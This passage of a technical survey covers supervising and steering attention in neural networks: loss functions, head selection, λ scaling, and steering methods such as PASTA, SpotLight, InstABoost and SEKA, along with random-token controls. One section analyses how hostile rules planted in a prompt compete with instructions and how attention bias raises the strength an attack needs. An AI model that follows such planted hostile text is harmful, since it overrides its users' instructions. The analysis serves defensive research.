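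With cross-entropy and 1.8 million sentence pairs, the alignment error of the attention fell from 50.6 to 43.3 per cent, while the alignment software had an error of 30.6 per cent. BLEU rose by 1.6 to 2.5 points on three test sets. With only 30,000 sentence pairs, BLEU rose by about 5 points.

Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah (2016), in *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation*, used the square root of the summed squared error. Blurring the targets, so that the neighbours of an aligned word got a small share, helped a little. In another experiment, they first trained the part of the network that computes attention, then froze it and trained only the part that outputs words. The attention agreed with human alignments slightly better than in the unguided network, with an F1 score of 47.4 against 45.8, but BLEU on one test set fell from 35.6 to 28.6. When they trained both parts together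 with both losses, BLEU rose to 36.8. A network with more accurate attention can evidently still translate worse if the rest of it hasn't adapted.

### Guidance for only part of the training

Guidance can also be given only at the start of training. Lindsey (2017), in *Pre-training Attention Mechanisms*, tried this on 100-by-100-pixel images with a handwritten digit somewhere in each. A recurrent network took ten glimpses at each image before classifying the digit. Its attention was a small movable grid rather than a set of weights over words, so the attention loss was the squared distance between the centres of the grid and the digit.

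Lindsey trained the network on this loss for 2,000 batches of 100 images and then switched to ordinary training on the digits' names. The error rate ended at 1.4 per cent instead of 1.9, and the network needed 3,000 batches rather than 42,000 to reach 95 per cent accuracy. However, a network that first learned to redraw its input, without being told where the digit was, also ended at 1.4 per cent. So knowing the digit's position wasn't necessary for the lower error, although learning to redraw took 20,000 batches instead of 2,000.

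In another version, a new network copied the glimpses of a trained one, and the weight of the copying loss shrank during training. At the setting Lindsey used most, the weight fell to 0.60 of its starting value after 1,000 batches and 0.006 after 10,000.

*Supervised Attention in Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (Yang and Tang, 2022) tested early guidance more directly. The network transcribed recordings of newspaper text read aloud into phones, the individual speech sounds. The marks came from forced alignment, in which an older speech recogniser uses a recording's known transcript to find where each phone starts and ends. The target spread attention evenly over each phone's stretch of the recording, and the loss was the summed squared error with a weight of 0.5. Yang and Tang either kept the loss on for all 30 epochs (passes through the training data) or switched it off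 after 15. They also tried a deliberately crude target that cut each recording into equal parts, one per phone.

| Attention target | Phone error, 30 epochs of guidance | Phone error, first 15 epochs only |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11.8% | – |
| forced alignment | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| equal parts | 8.7% | 8.0% |

Stopping the guidance early helped with both targets. After it stopped, the attention moved further from the alignments than it had been at the start of training, yet the network made fewer mistakes. Yang and Tang conclude that the loss may be too strong a constraint. Although the equal parts are wrong for nearly every phone, using them as the target produced about three quarters of the improvement, probably because the network learned to move through the recording from left to right.

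Stopping the guidance early no longer had a clear advantage when Yang and Tang also used CTC, a loss that only allows left-to-right alignments. The error was 6.6 per cent with guidance throughout and 6.5 per cent with guidance for half the time. On their other evaluation set, stopping early raised the error from 9.4 to 10.3 per cent.

### When supervising the weights failed

Recurrent classifiers have been less cooperative. Nguyen and colleagues trained LSTMs on hate speech, restaurant reviews and sentence pairs, and report that supervising the attention weights directly with human highlights did not work. They see the cause in the mismatch between weights that sum to 1 and marks that are each 0 or 1. Their solution was to leave the softmax weights alone and supervise another function of the same scores, the sigmoid:

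$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-e_i)}$$

Each $\beta_i$ lies between 0 and 1 regardless of the others, so all the marked words can be near 1 at once. In the running example the values are 0.67, 0.75, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.91. With marks $r_i$ of 1 or 0, the Jaccard overlap compares what the two sets share with everything that either contains:

$$J = \frac{\sum_i \beta_i r_i}{\sum_i \beta_i + \sum_i r_i - \sum_i \beta_i r_i} = \frac{1.47}{3.63 + 2 - 1.47} = 0.35$$

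The paper gives $J$ itself as the loss, but minimising $J$ would move attention away from the marked inputs. The intended loss is presumably $1 - J$, which is 0.65 here. The network still uses the softmax weights to compute the label.

This brought the attention closer to the highlights on all three datasets. It lowered accuracy only on the sentence pairs, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the instructions given to the annotators. The sigmoid also leaves the network more freedom in how it weights words. Scores of 5 and 10 both give a $\beta$ above 0.99, but under the softmax the word with a score of 10 gets almost 150 times the weight of the word with a score of 5.

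The failure probably came more from the kind of target than from the softmax. In the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues built other targets from parts of speech and word frequencies, scaled them to sum to 1, and supervised the softmax weights with the divergence. This improved the attention on the restaurant reviews and the sentence pairs. Supervising the softmax weights also worked in translation, where the target for an output word is often a single source word, so a mark and a weight differ little.

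They also noticed that stacking three or five LSTM layers instead of one made it harder to obtain human-like attention with any method. They attribute this to deeper layers mixing the words' information until the attention layer can hardly distinguish the words, and they doubt that attention in deep transformers will do better.

### Which layer and which heads

Researchers must also choose which of a transformer's attention heads to guide, a choice they don't face with a simple recurrent network. BERT has 144 heads, and there is little agreement on which to guide. Herrewijnen and colleagues averaged the 12 heads of the last layer and compared the average with the target. They note that others have supervised every head in every layer, or a few heads in each layer.

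Guiding the average of the heads' attention constrains a model less than guiding each head separately. Suppose one head gives all its attention to "awful" and another gives all of its to "truly". Their average is 0.5 on each word, which matches the target exactly. If each head were guided separately, each would have a squared error of 0.5, and training would push both towards the same pattern. Heads often do different jobs, so making them more alike could remove something useful.

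Stacey and colleagues therefore selected heads by experiment:

1. They supervised each head of the last layer on its own and recorded the accuracy.
2. They ranked the heads by the result.
3. They supervised the best 1, 3, 6, 9 or 12 heads together, with five training runs for each number.

Supervising three heads gave the best accuracy. Supervising all 12 still helped, but less. Supervising the last layer also worked better than supervising earlier ones. In the unguided model, 14.2 per cent of the attention from [CLS] went to punctuation. This fell to 7.7 per cent with three supervised heads and 0.9 per cent with 12. Even if three heads give the best accuracy, they may therefore be too few when the aim is to keep attention off punctuation such as exclamation marks.

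When Stacey and colleagues supervised the last layer, the layer below also changed, because the gradient passes through both. The share of the lower layer's attention on the first of the two sentences rose from 31.1 per cent to about 54 per cent, whether they supervised 3 heads or 12.

As an alternative, they added a new attention layer on top of BERT and computed the label from its weighted sum of word vectors, much as in a recurrent network. The label then depends on a single set of attention weights, although the word vectors have already exchanged information in the layers below. The improvement was slightly smaller than with the existing attention heads.

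Eilertsen and colleagues guided just one head, in a layer some way below the top. When they tried other heads and layers in the upper half of BERT, classification hardly changed, and neither did how closely the guided attention matched the highlights. This suggests that a single head can learn almost any pattern without much effect on the rest of the network. The other 143 heads are unguided, so the model still has many ways to use the words it used before.

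Guidance can also cover attention that doesn't come from [CLS]. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) describes a variant that averages the attention each word receives from all positions in the text. Guiding this average would also discourage attention from "awful" to "!" in the guided layer. *X-MuTeST* (2026) computes separate weights for guidance from the dot product of each word's hidden state with that of [CLS]. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz guide attention rollout, and therefore every layer at once.

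### How large to make λ

The task loss and the attention loss can push an input's score in opposite directions, and $\lambda$ determines where they balance. Suppose the exclamation mark helps to predict the label, so the task loss has a constant gradient of −0.05 with respect to the mark's score, which pushes the score up. Because the mark's target is zero, the divergence has a gradient of $\lambda a$, which pushes the score down. The two gradients cancel when the mark's attention is $a = 0.05/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the mark keeps 0.05 of the attention, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ it keeps 0.50, so the guidance has no effect.

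The same $\lambda$ means very different things for different losses. Herrewijnen and colleagues measured the attention losses of BERT before any training on the task, with softmax targets:

| Attention loss | Long film reviews (489 tokens) | Short film reviews (22 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| mass off the marks | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| divergence | 0.084 | 0.098 |
| mean absolute error | 0.00072 | 0.00075 |
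| order loss | 0.0001 | 0.059 |
| mean squared error | 0.0000008 | 0.00002 |

A two-way classifier that guesses has a task loss of about 0.69. On the long reviews with $\lambda = 1$, the mean squared error would make up roughly a millionth of the total loss, so it could have almost no effect on training. Stacey and colleagues also chose $\lambda = 1$ for BERT with a squared error, but their loss is far larger because they summed the error over short sentence pairs and normalized the marks by division instead of with a softmax.

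These differences in scale weaken some comparisons between losses. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for every loss, so a loss may have done badly only because it was too small relative to the task loss. To avoid this, Herrewijnen and colleagues first scaled each attention loss to match the task loss in the untrained model, and then searched for the best $\lambda$.

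Even so, no general value of $\lambda$ emerged. For BERT on the long reviews with squared error, the best $\lambda$ fell from 61.4 with 100 training reviews to 8.6 with 200, 0.34 with 500 and 0.10 with all 1,472, perhaps because guidance matters less when labels are plentiful. With the divergence, the best values also fell at first, from 7.56 to 1.01 and 0.28, but rose to 11.2 with all the reviews. Each search had only 20 trials and varied the learning rate at the same time, so chance probably explains part of this inconsistency.

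Some tasks tolerate a wide range of loss weights. Eilertsen and colleagues raised the weight from 0 to 100 and measured how well the most attended words overlapped with the highlights, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.02 without guidance, 0.54 at a weight of 10 and 0.57 at 100, while classification accuracy barely changed.

Stacey, Herrewijnen and their colleagues all chose $\lambda$ by how well the model classified held-out texts from the same collection as the training data. Since a misleading cue also helps the model classify those texts, they may have chosen a $\lambda$ too small to stop the network from using the cue.

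## How can attention be raised directly on chosen inputs?

Unlike attention supervision, direct stimulation usually leaves a network's parameters unchanged. Researchers mostly use it to steer large language models after training. The marked inputs are then part of the prompt, the text a user gives the model, such as an instruction or the one sentence in a long document that contains the answer.

### What a bias does to the weights

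The simplest rule adds a constant $B$, called a bias, to the attention score of each marked input before the softmax. This multiplies the exponentials of the marked scores by $e^B$, and the softmax then divides by a larger total. If the marked inputs had a share $m$ of the attention, their new share is

$$m' = \frac{m e^B}{m e^B + 1 - m}$$

In the review "awful film , truly !", the marked words "awful" and "truly" start with 0.30 of the attention, and the other inputs have 0.70. Setting $B = 2$ multiplies the 0.30 by $e^B \approx 7.39$, which gives 2.22, and leaves the 0.70 unchanged. Dividing 2.22 by the new total, 2.92, gives the marked words a share of 0.76.

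| | awful | film | , | truly | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original weight | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| weight with $B = 2$ | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

"Truly" still has twice the weight of "awful", and "!" still has ten times the weight of the comma. The bias only moves attention from one group to the other. To reach a particular share $t$, it has to be

$$B = \ln\frac{t}{1-t} - \ln\frac{m}{1-m}$$

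Here, a bias of 0.85 would give the marked words half the attention. If they had started with a share of 0.01, the bias would have to be 4.6.

In a recurrent classifier with one attention layer, biasing attention toward the chosen inputs is enough. In a transformer, steering also requires choosing which heads to bias and how large each bias should be.

### PASTA: a strong push in a few heads

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which multiplies the weight of every unmarked input by 0.01 after the softmax, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. In the example, the total unmarked weight falls from 0.70 to 0.007 before rescaling. Rescaling then raises the marked share from 0.30 to 0.30/0.307, or 0.98, and leaves "!" with less than 0.02. Adding a bias of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ to the marked scores before the softmax would have the same effect.

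The method multiplies the weights because adding a constant to the weights themselves would shrink the relative differences between marked words. Adding 1 to the weights of "awful" and "truly" and rescaling would give them 0.37 and 0.40. Their joint share would be about the same as with $B = 2$, but "truly" would no longer have twice the weight of "awful". Zhang and colleagues also warn against a factor of zero, which removes all other context from the steered heads and makes the output worse.

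Even a factor of 0.01 is too much if it applies everywhere. When they steered every head of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, it did worse than with no steering on a task that asked for answers in JSON, a structured data format. PASTA therefore selects its heads:

1. Take 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks.
2. Steer one head at a time and measure how well the model does on each task.
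3. Rank the heads separately for each task.
4. Keep the heads that are among the top $k$ in all four rankings.

With $k = 400$, 53 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads are in all four lists. If the rankings were unrelated, about 24 would be there by chance. So the tasks do agree on some heads, but a good part of the 53 probably reflects chance. Zhang and colleagues recommend steering 50 to 150 heads. Steering more made the model follow the instruction more closely, but at some point the content of its answers got worse.

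### SpotLight: a bias that depends on the current share

*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, a method designed to avoid choosing heads. It covers every head in every layer, but adds a bias only where the share of attention on the marked inputs, $m$, is below a target $t$. The bias is $\ln(t/m)$, so it grows as $m$ falls further below the target.

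This rule doesn't reach its target. With a share of 0.30 and a target of 0.60, the bias is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Doubling the marked weights does turn 0.30 into 0.60, but the unmarked inputs still have 0.70, and dividing by the total of 1.30 gives 0.46. Reaching 0.60 would take a bias of about 1.25. Venkateswaran and Contractor prove as much in their own appendix, where the new share is

$$m' = \frac{t}{1 + t - m}$$

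This is always below $t$ whenever $m$ is below $t$, so the target is an upper limit on what the push can achieve, even though the method appears to guarantee a minimum. At the target of 0.1 they used for all models and tasks, the shortfall is less than 0.01 and hardly matters. At a target of 0.60, a head that began with almost no attention on the marked inputs would end at 0.375.

With a target of 0.1, SpotLight would not change the attention in the film review, because the marked words already receive 0.30 of it. The exclamation mark would keep half. A low target helps ensure that a model doesn't overlook an instruction, but it does little against a misleading cue that attracts attention alongside the right words.

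Venkateswaran and Contractor got their best results with SpotLight by steering all heads, which seems to contradict the results with PASTA. The results probably differ because PASTA raises attention much more. In a head that gives the marked inputs 0.05 of its attention, PASTA would raise this to 0.84, whereas SpotLight with a target of 0.1 would raise it to 0.095.

They also tried scaling the attention weights directly to match the target, but this worked less well, especially at high targets. They thought this was because it disturbs the shape of the distribution. But scaling a group of weights and then rescaling all the weights to sum to 1 is equivalent to adding a bias to that group's scores. If they did rescale, the direct method may have done worse simply because it reached the target and so raised attention more.

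### InstABoost: one constant everywhere

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) use the plain rule from the start of this section in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. Their method, InstABoost, adds the same $B$ to the instruction's attention scores in all heads and layers. They choose the multiplier $e^B$ between 1 and 20 on held-out examples, so $B$ is at most 3. They argue that selecting heads is unnecessary, since a small constant bias changes little in a head that ignores the instruction.

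The table compares the marked share in four imaginary heads before and after steering. PASTA would change only the heads it had selected.

| Share before | InstABoost, $B = 2$ | SpotLight, target 0.60 | PASTA, factor 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.998 |

SpotLight changes the first head most. If that head served another purpose, such as connecting a pronoun with a name, SpotLight would shift over a third of its attention to the instruction. InstABoost barely changes that head, but a constant bias can't do much where a model gives the instruction almost no attention.

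### A theory of competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues also offer a theory of why a bias helps and when it harms. It builds on Logicbreaks, an earlier framework that treats a transformer layer as applying if-then rules. At each step, a rule applies if its condition is on the list of facts that hold so far, and applying it adds its conclusion to the list. Suppose the instruction is to answer in French, and the prompt also says that the customer's order number is 52. The first supplies an instruction rule and the second a competing rule. The two compete for attention, but the model should follow both. The prompt might also contain a hostile rule, such as one that cancels the instruction to answer in French.

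Let $n_I$ instruction rules and $n_C$ competing rules apply. The theory gives all of them the same score before steering. After steering, each instruction rule has an attention weight of $e^B/D$ and each competing rule has $1/D$, where

$$D = n_I e^B + n_C$$

The layer multiplies the weights by a fixed scale $\mu$ and adds the weighted conclusions to the facts. A fact counts as true if its value is at least 2/3 and false if it is at most 1/3.

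To erase a true fact, a hostile rule must lower the fact's value from 1 to 1/3. Ignoring a small error term, this requires a strength of at least $2D/(3\mu)$. A useful rule from the context has a strength of 1, so it contributes $\mu/D$ to its fact, which must be at least 2/3. The next table shows both quantities for two instruction rules, eight competing rules and $\mu = 12$.

| $B$ | $D$ | Strength a hostile rule needs | Contribution of a useful rule |
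|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.56 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 13.4 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 22.8 | 1.27 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 48.2 | 2.68 | 0.25 |

At $B = 2$, a hostile rule has to be more than twice as strong as before. But the useful rule drops below 2/3, and at $B = 3$ its fact counts as false. The model would then answer in French and ignore the order number. The bias weakens everything unmarked, hostile or helpful, so both columns depend on the same $D$, and no choice of $B$ can weaken one kind of rule without weakening the other.

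The protection also weakens as texts get longer. With 98 competing rules instead of 8, a bias of 2 raises the strength a hostile rule needs by only 13 per cent. The record of the model's own earlier steps also competes for attention, so the protection shrinks as the answer grows.

These results rest on the strong assumption that all rules that apply have exactly equal scores and all others score far lower. The bias must be smaller than that gap, or instruction rules that don't apply would start to attract attention. In a real language model, scores vary from word to word. Early layers can also copy the content of an instruction to other positions, where a bias on the instruction's own words doesn't affect it. The theory is a reasonable guide to the direction of the effects, but we can't use it to calculate a good $B$ for a real model.

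Guardieiro and colleagues tested it on a small network trained on logic puzzles, to which they added repeated hostile text. The larger the bias, the more repetitions it took to make the network forget a fact or suppress a rule, which supports the claim about protection. A third attack, meant to force false facts on the network, didn't work reliably, so they measured how much the output still varied with the input. Without hostile text, accuracy fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 per cent as $B$ rose from 0 to 2.5. The suppression of useful context hardly appeared at these values, so the test provides little evidence about that effect.

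They also try to prove that SpotLight is especially likely to suppress useful context, but the proof wrongly assumes that the marked inputs' share of attention reaches the target. Venkateswaran and Contractor showed that it falls short. When the marked inputs start with a share of 0.30 and the target is 0.60, the unmarked inputs keep 0.54 of the attention, whereas the proof allows them at most 0.40. In experiments, SpotLight at high targets did make a model neglect the user's question, but the theorem overstates how soon this should happen.

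### SEKA: editing the keys

Changing a key also changes every attention score that depends on it. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, use this in a method called SEKA, which edits the keys of the marked tokens before the model computes any scores. First they have to find out in which direction to push a key:

1. GPT-4o, a language model, writes pairs of sentences and questions. One sentence is "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds."
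2. The model to be steered reads each sentence after a question it answers, after an unrelated question about a climate model, and with no question.
3. For each head, the method collects the keys of the answer, here "capital", in all three conditions.
4. It computes how the keys without a question vary together with the keys after the right question. A singular value decomposition sorts the directions of this shared variation by strength, and the method keeps the strongest.
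5. It steers only heads in which the keys differ enough between the right and the unrelated question.

SEKA can also use a second set of directions, taken from the unrelated questions, but Li and colleagues gave it no weight in 12 of their 15 final settings. Without it, the edit is

$$k' = k + g P k$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the key that lies along the chosen directions and $g$ is a number called the gain (it absorbs a factor of one half in the original formula). This stretches that part by a factor of $1 + g$ and leaves the rest alone. The score that position $i$ gives to a marked token $j$ changes by

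$$B_{ij} = \frac{g\, q_i \cdot P k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

So SEKA also amounts to a score bias, but the bias differs for every pair of positions and can even be negative. For example, if a key is (2, 1), the chosen direction is the first axis, and $g$ is 0.5, the new key is (3, 1). Ignoring the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, a query (1, 1) then gives a score of 4 instead of 3, but a query (−1, 1) gives −2 instead of −1. For the second query, highlighting the token reduces the attention it receives. This may be why, on a task that asked the model to change pronouns, the best gain for Gemma-3-12B was −0.5.

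It isn't clear how much the learned directions matter. On one benchmark, random directions in the same heads worked nearly as well for three of five models. A random projection usually keeps a fraction of the original dot product, so it also magnifies any existing differences in the query's attention scores.

AdaSEKA, a variant, learns four sets of directions from four datasets, two of which also supply its test tasks. For each prompt, it mixes the sets according to how well each matches the last token's query. Reversing the sign of a direction changes its match with the query but not the projection $P$. Singular value decomposition gives each direction an arbitrary sign, so a set may get a negative coefficient only because of that sign. The best gains for Gemma-3-12B were again negative on two of three tasks, one of them −5.0.

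### Time, memory and tuning

SEKA's main advantage is speed. Current language models often run on FlashAttention, a program that computes attention in blocks and never stores the full table of weights. For a prompt of 4,362 tokens, the average in the speed test by Li and colleagues, that table would have 19 million entries per head. PASTA has to change the entries, so it needs the table. SEKA has finished its work before FlashAttention starts. They measured the following with the language model Qwen3-8B:

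| Method | Seconds per prompt | Peak memory, ten prompts at once |
|---|---|---|
| no steering | 0.55 | 27.6 GB |
| SEKA | 0.58 | 27.7 GB |
| AdaSEKA | 0.82 | 43.2 GB |
| PASTA | 1.58 | 50.8 GB |

SEKA adds 0.03 seconds and PASTA adds 1.03. SpotLight also needs the current attention weights. Venkateswaran and Contractor report that it increased the time per answer by 3 to 33 per cent in tests with two models and four datasets. They also report that it needs more memory because it prevents some caching. InstABoost's constant doesn't depend on the current attention weights, so in principle a program could add it without storing them.

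The methods differ even more in preparation. Li and colleagues report that PASTA's search for heads took about two hours per model, while SEKA's took one or two minutes. But SEKA has four settings to tune, and the best value of the main one, its gain, ranged from −0.5 to 2.42 across models and tasks. Li and colleagues tuned SEKA on 500 examples for two of their tasks and on a smaller set for the third. SpotLight and InstABoost have one setting each, which makes them easier to use on a new task without labelled data.

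### Stimulation during training

A language model that gets an attention bias only after training has never learned to work with altered attention. If the same bias is also applied during training, the rest of the network can adapt to it.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Using Prior Knowledge to Guide BERT's Attention in Semantic Textual Matching Tasks*, did this for models that judge whether two sentences mean the same. Their knowledge came from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. Each pair of words gets a similarity $S_{ij}$, which is 1 for synonyms, between 0 and 1 for other related words, and 0 for pairs that WordNet can't compare. While fine-tuning BERT and when using it, they multiply the scores in the first layer by these values:

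$$e_{ij} = \frac{(q_i \cdot k_j)\, S_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Multiplying scores by similarity is questionable because it favours dissimilar words when scores are negative. If two words both have a score of 2 and only the first is similar, their scores become 2 and 0, and the first gets 7.4 times as much attention as the second. If both scores are −2, they become −2 and 0, and the second gets 7.4 times as much attention as the first. Adding a bias would favour the similar word in both cases. Because training continues with the rule in place, BERT can presumably learn to avoid negative scores for words that matter.

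They chose this kind of knowledge after a pilot study. Training BERT on extra sentences with synonyms swapped in improved its performance, while five other ways of altering the sentences, such as inserting random words, reduced it. This suggested that BERT still had something to learn about synonyms. They applied the similarities in the first layer because its attention is broad and unspecialised. Applying them in all layers hindered learning.

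They also tried the method in ESIM, a recurrent network that compares the LSTM states of the two sentences word by word. The table gives F1 for MRPC and TwitterURL, accuracy for QQP, and 100 times the correlation with human ratings for STS-B.

| Dataset | ESIM | ESIM with similarities | BERT | BERT with similarities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (4,076 training pairs) | 78.5 | 79.1 | 87.0 | 88.3 |
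| STS-B (5,749) | 47.2 | 59.3 | 84.4 | 85.1 |
| TwitterURL (42,220) | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| QQP (over 380,000) | 87.5 | 87.6 | 90.8 | 90.7 |

The recurrent network gained far more than BERT on two of the datasets, probably because BERT had already learned much about word meanings before fine-tuning. BERT benefited mainly when it had only hundreds of training pairs. On MRPC, BERT scored 88.0 when it learned the synonyms from extra training sentences instead, so most of its gain there came from the synonym knowledge rather than from putting that knowledge into the attention. However, each pass through the data took about half as long with the attention method.

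A network can also learn for itself how far to trust the knowledge. Margatina, Baziotis and Potamianos (2019), in *Attention-based Conditioning Methods for External Knowledge Integration*, gave the attention layer of an LSTM a list of numbers $c_i$ for each word, taken from six dictionaries of sentiment, emotion and psychology. "Awful" would come with a negative sentiment score, for instance, and a word missing from a dictionary gets zeros there. In their most successful version, these numbers control a gate on the hidden state, and the score depends on the result:

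$$e_i = v^\top\big(\sigma(W c_i + b) \odot h_i\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The context vector is still the weighted sum of the original hidden states, so the dictionaries affect only how much each word counts. Unlike a fixed bias, the gate doesn't have to favour the listed words, because $W$, $b$ and $v$ are learned from the labels. The network can still learn to attend to the exclamation mark if it predicts the label in the training data.

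The gate outperformed the plain network on all six tasks, by 0.2 to 2.2 points, although several of these gains are no larger than the variation between training runs. On descriptions of emotional experiences, it raised F1 only from 53.2 to 53.4, while attaching the same dictionary numbers to the word vectors at the input raised F1 to 57.1. For that task, information about word meaning evidently improved the network more than guidance about which words to attend to.

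## Does attention supervision improve accuracy, and is the knowledge the cause?

If a guided model is more accurate than an unguided one, the marks may have taught it which words matter, or the extra loss may have helped whichever words it favoured. A random-token control can distinguish the two. It uses the same loss and the same number of marked words, but picks the words at random. For the review "awful film , truly !", where a person marked "awful" and "truly", the control might mark "film" and the comma. If the control improves the model just as much, the knowledge wasn't the cause. (Experiments with images have a counterpart in which the loss favours irrelevant regions.)

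### Early gains, without a control

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) wanted to rank attribution methods by how much their output helps a student network learn to imitate a teacher network. They first checked that highlights from people can help a student at all. They trained BERT on film reviews and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to pull the last layer's attention, averaged over its heads, towards the highlighted words. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

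| Training reviews | 600 | 900 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| BERT with attention supervision | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

The gain shrank from 6.0 points to 2.9 as the number of reviews doubled. Training on 600 reviews with highlights worked about as well as training on 1,200 without them, so highlighting saves no money if it doubles the cost of labelling a review.

The unguided scores also look low. Herrewijnen and colleagues trained BERT on 1,472 reviews from the same collection and got an F1 score of 0.92 without guidance. The two experiments differ in their settings and test data, but a stronger baseline would probably have left less room for guidance to improve the score.

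Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird, a transformer for long texts, on short film reviews, and tested it on the same kind of review and on three kinds it was not trained on. The table shows the mean accuracy and standard deviation over three runs for attention supervision with a squared-error loss.

| Test data | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| short film reviews (in-domain) | 94.22 ± 0.77 | 94.71 ± 0.75 |
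| Amazon product reviews | 90.72 ± 1.36 | 91.88 ± 0.53 |
| Yelp reviews | 92.07 ± 2.66 | 94.70 ± 0.18 |
| long film reviews | 89.83 ± 6.79 | 95.83 ± 1.15 |

They found no significant in-domain gain with any loss function, but larger gains on the unfamiliar reviews. The 6-point gain on long film reviews is less than one standard deviation of the unguided runs. Results vary much less across the guided runs, so guidance may have prevented bad runs more than it improved a typical one.

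Joshi and colleagues also replaced the highlights with marks from two sentiment dictionaries. These worked about as well on the unfamiliar reviews, and sometimes better. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a dictionary holds more general knowledge than highlights from one dataset. But they had no random-token control, so they can't rule out that it hardly mattered which words the loss favoured.

### Half a million sentence pairs

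Stacey and colleagues did include a control of this kind, in an experiment with far more data and runs. Their sentence pairs came from SNLI, which has three labels: the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The wording of the second sentence often reveals the label, and this well-known misleading cue lets a model score well while ignoring the first sentence.

They fine-tuned BERT on about 550,000 SNLI pairs, supervising the three heads that had responded best. The attention targets came from the annotators' written explanations and highlights. In the control, they shuffled the targets among the words within each sentence of a pair. The guided and unguided results below are percentages averaged over 25 runs.

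| Test set | Unguided | Guided | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | 89.50 |
| SNLI-hard: pairs that a model seeing only the second sentence got wrong | 79.36 | 80.15 | 78.84 |
| MNLI: pairs from other kinds of text (mean of two sets) | 72.40 | 73.28 | 71.37 |
| HANS: pairs on which common grammatical shortcuts fail | 56.83 | 58.42 | – |
| ANLI: pairs that people wrote to be hard for models | 31.81 | 31.41 | – |

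The gain on SNLI is small, about 39 more correct answers among 9,824 pairs, but with 25 runs on each side the probability of such a difference arising by chance is below one in a hundred million. The gain on HANS is the largest but the least certain, because it is no longer significant after correcting for testing seven datasets. On ANLI, BERT did no better than guessing among three labels with or without guidance, so we can conclude little from the lack of a gain there. With guidance, DeBERTa, a stronger model, improved from 92.59% to 92.69% on SNLI, a record at the time.

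The type of explanation made little difference. On the development set, written explanations added 0.46 points, highlights added 0.52, and the two together added 0.57. Stacey and colleagues also adapted a loss from Pruthi and colleagues, which guides the average of all the attention heads. With that loss, the gain on SNLI was 0.22 points instead of 0.40, but the gain on MNLI was the same.

Supervising all 12 heads raised the share of the last layer's attention from [CLS] that went to the first sentence and the separator after it, from 22.86 per cent in the unguided model to 50.89 per cent. The words that most often ranked first in attention changed from ones like "a" and "is" to ones like "man" and "outside". Stacey and colleagues suggest that the shift to the first sentence may explain the gain on SNLI-hard, where the second sentence alone is misleading.

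The shuffled control casts some doubt on the idea that the gain comes from the amount of attention on the first sentence. Shuffling within each sentence left the first sentence its full share of the target attention but placed it on arbitrary words. If the amount were what mattered, the shuffled targets should have helped on SNLI-hard too, but they lowered accuracy by half a point. So it seems to matter which words receive the attention, and this is the best evidence in these experiments that the knowledge itself can help.

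### Random words often do as well

Herrewijnen and colleagues reached a different result with smaller training sets. They used four datasets: two of film reviews, one of hate speech, and one of readers' comments for or against a topic. They trained BERT and DeBERTa on 100, 200 or 500 texts and on each full dataset, with five attention losses and three runs per setting. For the control, they marked as many random tokens in each text as the annotators had marked, avoiding the annotators' choices where possible.

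The next table gives F1 scores for BERT trained on the long film reviews. The guided rows average the results of the five losses.

| Training reviews | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,472 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Film reviews** | | | | |
| unguided | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| human marks | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| random marks | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| **Yelp reviews** | | | | |
| unguided | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
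| human marks | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| random marks | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

With 500 training reviews, human marks raised the score on Yelp by 0.23 and random marks raised it by 0.21, so most of the gain evidently didn't depend on what the annotators knew. With all 1,472 reviews, there was hardly any gain.

The results behind these averages vary widely. On the film reviews, with 100 reviews and a squared error, human marks gave 0.71 and random marks 0.41. With 500 reviews and an absolute error, random marks did better, with 0.92 against 0.81. Across the 20 combinations of five losses and four training sizes, human marks did better on the film reviews 14 times and random marks 5 times, with one tie. Human marks may have a small advantage, but three runs per setting are too few to establish it.

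Some of the apparent gains over the unguided model have a more mundane cause. With 200 sentences from SST, the collection of short film reviews, unguided BERT scored 0.37, and always giving the same answer would score 0.33. Four of the five losses raised this to 0.86 or 0.87 with human marks, and to between 0.84 and 0.89 with random ones. The unguided model had not learned the task at all. With 100 sentences, the search for good settings had picked a learning rate of one ten-millionth for it, at which BERT barely changes in the 35 training steps that so few texts allow. (The paper prints the same scores for BERT on SST and on hate speech. They seem to belong to SST, since DeBERTa reaches only about 0.7 on the hate speech.)

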